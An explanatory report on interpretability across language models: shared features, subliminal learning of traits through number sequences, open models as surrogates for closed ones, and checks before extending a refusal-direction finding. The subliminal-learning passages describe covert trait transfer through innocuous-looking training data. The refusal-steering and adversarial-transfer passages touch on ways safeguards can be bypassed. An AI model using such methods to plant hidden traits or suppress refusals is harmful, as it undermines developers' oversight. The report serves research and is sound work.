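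Whether a feature recurs across models may depend more on how common it is than on whether it is structural. Features for rare surface forms were the least likely to reappear with a new seed, and steering vectors for less common languages were less likely to transfer. Features that are active on a lot of text have more influence on how an autoencoder or a map turns out. Some less basic concepts still recur widely. Refusal, for example, has a similar linear form in many open models.

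A difference in size limits what can transfer between models. A map from a model of width 2,000 to one of width 4,000 can fill at most 2,000 of the larger model's dimensions, however good the fit. In all three pairs that Chen and colleagues tested, mapping from the smaller model to the larger one increased the receiving model's loss by a greater percentage than mapping the other way (39% versus 8% for Gemma). A large model may therefore have features that its smaller relative lacks, even if the smaller model's features usually exist in the larger one.

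The effect of shared training data is harder to isolate. The stitched models came from the same families, so each pair had similar training data, the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture. Ognev's models came from different families, but they probably learned from many of the same web pages. Usama and Chang cite earlier experiments identifying overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similar representations. Their result for untrained models shows that architecture alone can produce high scores.

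### Traits that pass between related models

Some connections inside a model seem to depend on its particular weights. Cloud and colleagues found evidence of this in 2025, in an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the sequences. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. The trait passed mainly between models that started from the same weights.

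One proposed explanation is that a model's representations of unrelated tokens overlap. Suppose the direction for cats is (1, 0) and the direction that raises the score of the digit 7 is (0.6, 0.8). Each unit of "cat" also adds 0.6 to the score of 7, so training a student to write more sevens could push it towards cats. In a model with different starting weights, the two directions might be perpendicular, and training on the sevens would not push it towards cats. Both models could still have a good feature for cats and place cats at similar distances from other animals.

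Subliminal learning is fragile even when the teacher and student start from the same model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using LoRA at different ranks. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate rose to 50.4% at rank 32 but only 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

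The effect also depended on the system prompt. When Nief and colleagues left out the prompt they had used in training, the rate at rank 32 was only 12.9%. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

A trait often fails to pass even between two copies of the same model, so when it fails to pass between different models, a difference in their features may not be the reason. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether LoRA explains the transfer there too.

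## When an open model can stand in for a closed one

Comparing two models' features directly requires activations from both, so outsiders can't do it with GPT-4o or Claude. Researchers who study Llama to learn about GPT use Llama as a surrogate, an open-weight model that stands in for a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how good a surrogate is instead of assuming it is good. Most of their tests need only log-probabilities from the closed model.

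### Reading one direction of the last layer

As in the toy example about Lyon, the log-odds between two answers are a dot product:

log-odds = z · v

For a true-or-false question, z is the final activation after rescaling, and v is the unembedding matrix's vector for "true" minus its vector for "false". The direction v is the same for every prompt.

Suppose an API returns log-probabilities of −0.2 for "true" and −1.9 for "false". The log-odds are −0.2 − (−1.9) = 1.7, in favour of "true". A researcher then removes one sentence from the prompt and asks again. The log-probabilities are now −0.9 and −0.6, so the log-odds are −0.3 and "false" is more likely. The sentence's attribution is the difference it made, 1.7 − (−0.3) = 2.0.

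If z′ is the activation without the sentence, then

attribution = (z − z′) · v = ‖z − z′‖ × ‖v‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change in the activation and v. Removing a sentence could move the activation a long way and still give an attribution of zero, if the movement were at right angles to v. An API user sees only the product, while someone with the weights can see each factor.

A model may divide its probability among "true", "True" and "TRUE", so Chlenski and colleagues add up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer. This makes the equation approximate, but in the open models the combined score was highly correlated with the score for a single token.

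### Four kinds of fidelity

The researchers define four measures of how well a surrogate matches its target. For true-or-false questions, each measure is a squared correlation (r²), which is 1 if one set of values is an exact linear function of the other and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

- Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds on the same prompts.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions when the same pieces of text are removed.
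- Mechanistic fidelity compares something internal, such as how far the activation moves, the cosine of its angle with v, or how much attention the model pays to each sentence. It requires the weights of both models.
- Cross-level fidelity compares an internal measurement in the surrogate with the attributions in the target. It requires only the surrogate's weights, and it comes closest to what someone studying Llama to learn about GPT wants to know.

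If a linear map turned one model's activations into the other's and matched their v directions, the models' log-odds would be proportional and r² would be 1. A low r² therefore rules out such a map. Two models can still have a high r² without one, because they can agree along one direction and differ along thousands of others.

### Answers and evidence on BoolQ

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four from the Llama family, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. They removed each sentence in turn, including the instructions and the question. The table gives the median r² over pairs of models.

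| Comparison | Among open models | Open with closed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Attributions | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Distance the activation moves | 0.843 | needs both models' weights |
| Alignment of that movement with v | 0.201 | needs both models' weights |
| Attention patterns | 0.904 | needs both models' weights |
| One model's attention with the other's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 |

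The "closed" models include three large Llama models, which the researchers ran through an API because they lacked computing capacity. As a result, only 15 of the 30 open-closed pairs involve GPT or Gemini.

To test whether an attribution fidelity of 0.404 simply reflects the effect that removing the question has on every model, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among pieces of text with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. Shuffling lowered r² from 0.451 to 0.175 over all pairs, and from 0.404 to 0.017 on passage sentences alone. The models' attributions therefore agree to some extent about which sentences matter. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the remaining disagreement, because r² between an open model and GPT-4o could still reach about 0.95 despite that variation.

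Relying on attention is a common but risky shortcut, because two models can attend to the same sentences and draw different conclusions from them. The value of 0.001 slightly overstates the problem, because attributions can be negative but attention can't. When the researchers ignored the sign of another model's attributions, attention explained about 20% of the variation in their size, and 12% to 14% for passage sentences alone. The distance that the surrogate's activation moved explained much more, 42.5% on passage sentences. So an internal measurement can help find the sentences that affect another model's answer, even if it can't show which answer they support.

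The 0.843 agreement on how far activations move is also inflated, because much of it reflects the kind of text removed. Deleting part of the instructions moves every model's activation a lot. On passage sentences alone, agreement falls to 0.599.

Chlenski and colleagues also read the true-or-false direction at earlier layers of the open models. Agreement on attributions stayed below about 0.08 through the first half of the network, then rose to about 0.40 at the end. Random directions reached only 0.11 there, so most of the final agreement is specific to the question. The low early values may mean that the models process the passage differently, or that v has little meaning before the later layers.

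### Separating agreement on the answer from agreement on confidence

Prediction fidelity is much higher because the prompts have two possible correct answers, so the gap between 0.669 and 0.404 may not show that models agree on answers more than on the reasons for them.

Suppose model A gives four true statements log-odds of 4, 4, 6 and 6, and model B gives them 4, 6, 4 and 6. A's log-odds don't help predict B's, and r² is 0. If we add four false statements with the same values made negative, the pooled r² is 0.92, because both models give positive numbers to true statements and negative ones to false statements. Agreement between attributions isn't inflated this way, because each attribution is one log-odds minus another, which removes any offset the correct answer adds to both.

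The next table shows the results after the researchers separated the BoolQ prompts by correct answer. The values are again medians for open-closed pairs.

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Both models correct, answer "true" | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| Both models correct, answer "false" | 0.150 | 0.489 |

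The gap almost disappears within one correct answer. When both models are right, they agree much more on the evidence than on how confident to be. The last two rows need some care because keeping only the prompts both models get right narrows the range of log-odds, which by itself lowers r². Still, the paper's claim that models often agree on the answer but disagree on why holds mainly for the pooled scores.

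Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across all 55 pairs of models, its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by attribution fidelity.

### Other tasks and missing numbers

The researchers repeated the comparison on WinoGrande, ANLI and RACE. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, in three rounds of increasing difficulty, and RACE is a set of multiple-choice reading questions. Because ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, the researchers used a generalisation of r² for them, and its values are not comparable with the r² values from the other datasets.

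| Test, open-closed pairs | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, removing single words | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.457 | 0.239 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.410 | 0.203 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.475 | 0.223 |
| RACE | 0.751 | 0.314 |

Pooled prediction fidelity exceeded attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across all these settings. The drop for single words is a problem for anyone who uses an open model to highlight the individual words that explain a closed model's answer.

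The ANLI and RACE figures are less reliable than they appear. Each API returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so when a model was nearly certain of one answer, the others could be missing. For ANLI, between 13.5% and 51% of the scores were missing, depending on the API model, and the researchers filled them in with a low value. On BoolQ, they dropped incomplete cases instead. Filling in the BoolQ gaps lowered the open-closed attribution fidelity from 0.404 to 0.165, so the handling of missing scores can affect the result more than the difference between two surrogates. However, dropping incomplete cases excludes the ones on which the closed model is most confident.

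In another experiment, the researchers replaced the system prompt instead of removing text. Using ten alternative prompts on ANLI's third round raised the average agreement between models' predictions from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shifts that a new prompt caused in one model barely correlated with the shifts in another, with an average r² of 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, r² was only 0.095, although their predictions agreed at 0.840. A model can therefore be a poor guide to how another model will respond to new instructions, even when both come from the same developer.

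All these tests measure the first token of an answer chosen from a few fixed options, and the researchers leave open-ended writing to future work. Removing text can also produce prompts unlike anything a user would send. The results show which inputs affect each model's answers, but supporting a claim about a circuit would require intervening inside the model.

### When Qwen's evidence matches GPT-4o's

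Averages can hide the prompts on which a surrogate works well. For each BoolQ prompt, Chlenski and colleagues calculated how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on any one sentence in the passage, which they call the prompt's support. In the third of prompts with the highest support, Qwen's most influential sentence was also GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that top third, a randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched 63% of the time. Much of the agreement therefore comes from prompts on which word overlap with the question is enough to identify the sentence.

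Support depends only on Qwen, so a researcher can calculate it without querying the closed model. Qwen's confidence cannot be used in place of support. Across six models behind APIs, the typical match was 57% on the prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the others. A model can have high confidence in an answer that does not depend on any single sentence.

This works mostly for "true" answers, because a single sentence in the passage often states them outright. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, and removing a sentence can't reveal that.

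A surrogate also works badly for mistakes it doesn't share. When the closed model was wrong, its top sentence matched Qwen's on 66% to 80% of the high-support prompts if Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but on only 40% to 49% if Qwen was right. Someone who wants to know why GPT-4o made a mistake should therefore first check whether the surrogate makes it too.

According to the paper, language models wrote most of the appendices containing this case study and the shuffling tests, and people checked and edited them. The researchers have released their code and results, so others can check the numbers.

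### Using Llama's confidence for GPT-4

In November 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 returned no probabilities, so *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used an open model as a surrogate. The study paired GPT-4's answer to each multiple-choice question with the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer, even when the two answers differed. The goal was high confidence on the questions that GPT-4 got right.

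To score a set of confidences, they ranked the questions from most to least confident, calculated GPT-4's accuracy on the top question, the top two, and so on through the full list, and averaged the results. Suppose a model gets three of four questions right. If the question it missed is ranked last, the accuracies are 100%, 100%, 100% and 75%, an average of about 94%. If that question is ranked first, they are 0%, 50%, 67% and 75%, an average of 48%.

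This score rose when Llama's probabilities replaced the confidence that each model stated in words. It went from 80.5% to 82.1% for GPT-4, from 73.5% to 76.3% for Claude v1.3, and from 59% to about 72% for GPT-3.5. The gain for GPT-4 is small. On a measure of how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, Llama's probabilities scored 65.7% and GPT-4's stated confidence scored about 65%.

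Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama's probability worked better, at 69.9%, mainly because GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 on half of the questions, which left those questions tied. Giving Llama's probability a weight of only 0.1%, enough to break the ties, produced 86% of the best mixture's improvement in the average-accuracy score.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether Llama 2's confidence predicted which questions GPT-4 answered correctly. They conclude that weaker models can estimate GPT-4's internal confidence, but they had no probabilities from GPT-4 to compare with Llama's. A better explanation of their results, which they also give, is that the same questions are hard for both models. GPT-4's right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with those of the 13-billion-parameter version, which was a worse surrogate.

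Later evidence supports the explanation based on difficulty. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. The two predicted Llama's results about equally well, and Qwen's too, so neither had a noticeable advantage in predicting itself. They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the records of eight models. It predicted their correctness an average of 2.2 percentage points more accurately than separate versions trained on each model's records. A surrogate can therefore forecast another model's errors without having similar activations.

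### Claude's and GPT's words beside Llama's activations

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) combines closed and open models differently, using behaviour from the closed models and activations from the open ones. Dadfar asked Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 to write 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when they process the question "what are you?", inventing words if necessary. All three used words such as "shimmer", "loop" and "resonance". Dadfar could not access these models' activations, so he gave the same task to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

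He recorded Llama's activations at the word "glint" when the model was describing its own processing and when it was describing light on a lake, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction at an early layer of the 70-billion-parameter model raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.8 to 16.6. Telling Llama in the prompt that it was only statistical pattern-matching reduced the number, with an effect about twice as large.

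He also looked for correlations between the words and the activations. Across 50 runs without steering, Llama used "loop" and similar words more often when the size of its activation at one token better predicted the size at the next (r = 0.44). In 25 texts about other subjects, such as roller coasters, the correlation was 0.05. In Qwen, the strongest correlation was between "mirror" and slow oscillations in the size of the activations (r = 0.62), and it also disappeared in texts about other subjects.

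Dadfar takes these results as evidence that self-reports can track what a model is computing, but one of his controls weakens that interpretation. In Llama, the word "pull", which the prompt uses for each numbered observation, had a correlation of 0.40 with the same measure, nearly as high as that of "loop". The relationship may therefore come from how closely a run followed the numbered format. The comparison texts would not rule this out if they lacked that format, as the roller coaster essay he quotes does.

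The relationships between words and activations differed even between the two open models, which is a bigger problem for extending the result to closed ones. If Llama's "loop" and Qwen's "mirror" accompany different properties of the activations, there is no reason to expect any particular relationship in Claude or GPT. Dadfar acknowledges that he tested steering only in Llama and cannot verify that the closed models use the same mechanisms. He counts the shared vocabulary as evidence of generality because he thinks different training data should have produced different words. But the companies probably train on many of the same web pages, so similar wording is weak evidence of similar activations.

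### How different features can produce the same outputs

Two models can produce nearly identical outputs and still have different representations. By a known theorem, if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then under a mild condition a linear map relates their final activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same.

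For example, one image classifier might arrange four classes around a circle in the order cat, dog, car, truck, and another in the order cat, car, dog, truck. Both could recognise cats with near certainty and differ only in how they divide the tiny remaining probability among the wrong answers, yet no linear map turns one circle into the other. Nielsen and colleagues found real image classifiers with similarly good performance and dissimilar representations, though they did not test language models. They also define a stricter measure of how close two models' outputs are, and closeness by this measure limits how much the final activations can differ.

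Some inputs designed to mislead an open model also mislead closed ones, but this does not prove that the models share features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that different models switch from one answer to another at boundaries that lie close together, so one altered input can cross both.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) illustrates this with two networks that give the same output for every input but use different activations. Suppose one computes the activation (2, 1) and outputs the first number, while the other computes (1, 2) and outputs the second. Both output 2, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But subtracting 3 from the first number in each activation changes the first network's output to −1 and leaves the second's at 2. These networks would have perfect prediction and attribution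 fidelity, yet a steering direction copied from one to the other would fail.

### Checks before extending a finding

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in Qwen that controls whether it refuses a request, and wants to know whether the finding applies to a GPT model. These checks go roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Run the same prompts on both models, with the same system prompt, and compare their mistakes as well as their overall refusal rates. Record the date and the exact model, and repeat the run later. In the tests by Chlenski and colleagues, Gemini gave identical results in five repeats, but its attributions had a correlation of only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier.

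2. Look for the direction in open models from other families, and confirm by intervention that it affects refusal in each. If it works in Qwen but not in Llama, there is little reason to expect it in GPT.

3. Remove parts of each prompt and check whether the same parts matter to both models. Compare prompts with the same correct answer or the same decision, report how many scores were missing, and include a simple baseline such as word overlap. If the API returns no log-probabilities, sampling the answer many times gives an estimate. For example, 85 refusals in 100 runs correspond to log-odds of ln(85/15) ≈ 1.7, and 43 in 100 to about −0.3. This fails if the model always gives the same answer. With reasoning switched on, it still measures behaviour, but the log-odds no longer correspond to one activation, because each answer follows a different reasoning text.

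4. Test whether the internal finding adds anything. Readings along Qwen's direction should predict which new requests GPT refuses better than Qwen's own refusals do. Otherwise, the researcher could have made the same prediction without opening Qwen.

5. Ask the developer, or an evaluator with access to activations, to look for a corresponding direction in the GPT model and intervene on it. Until someone has done so, the researcher can say that the direction controls refusal in Qwen and that GPT behaves similarly under the conditions tested, but not that GPT uses the same feature.
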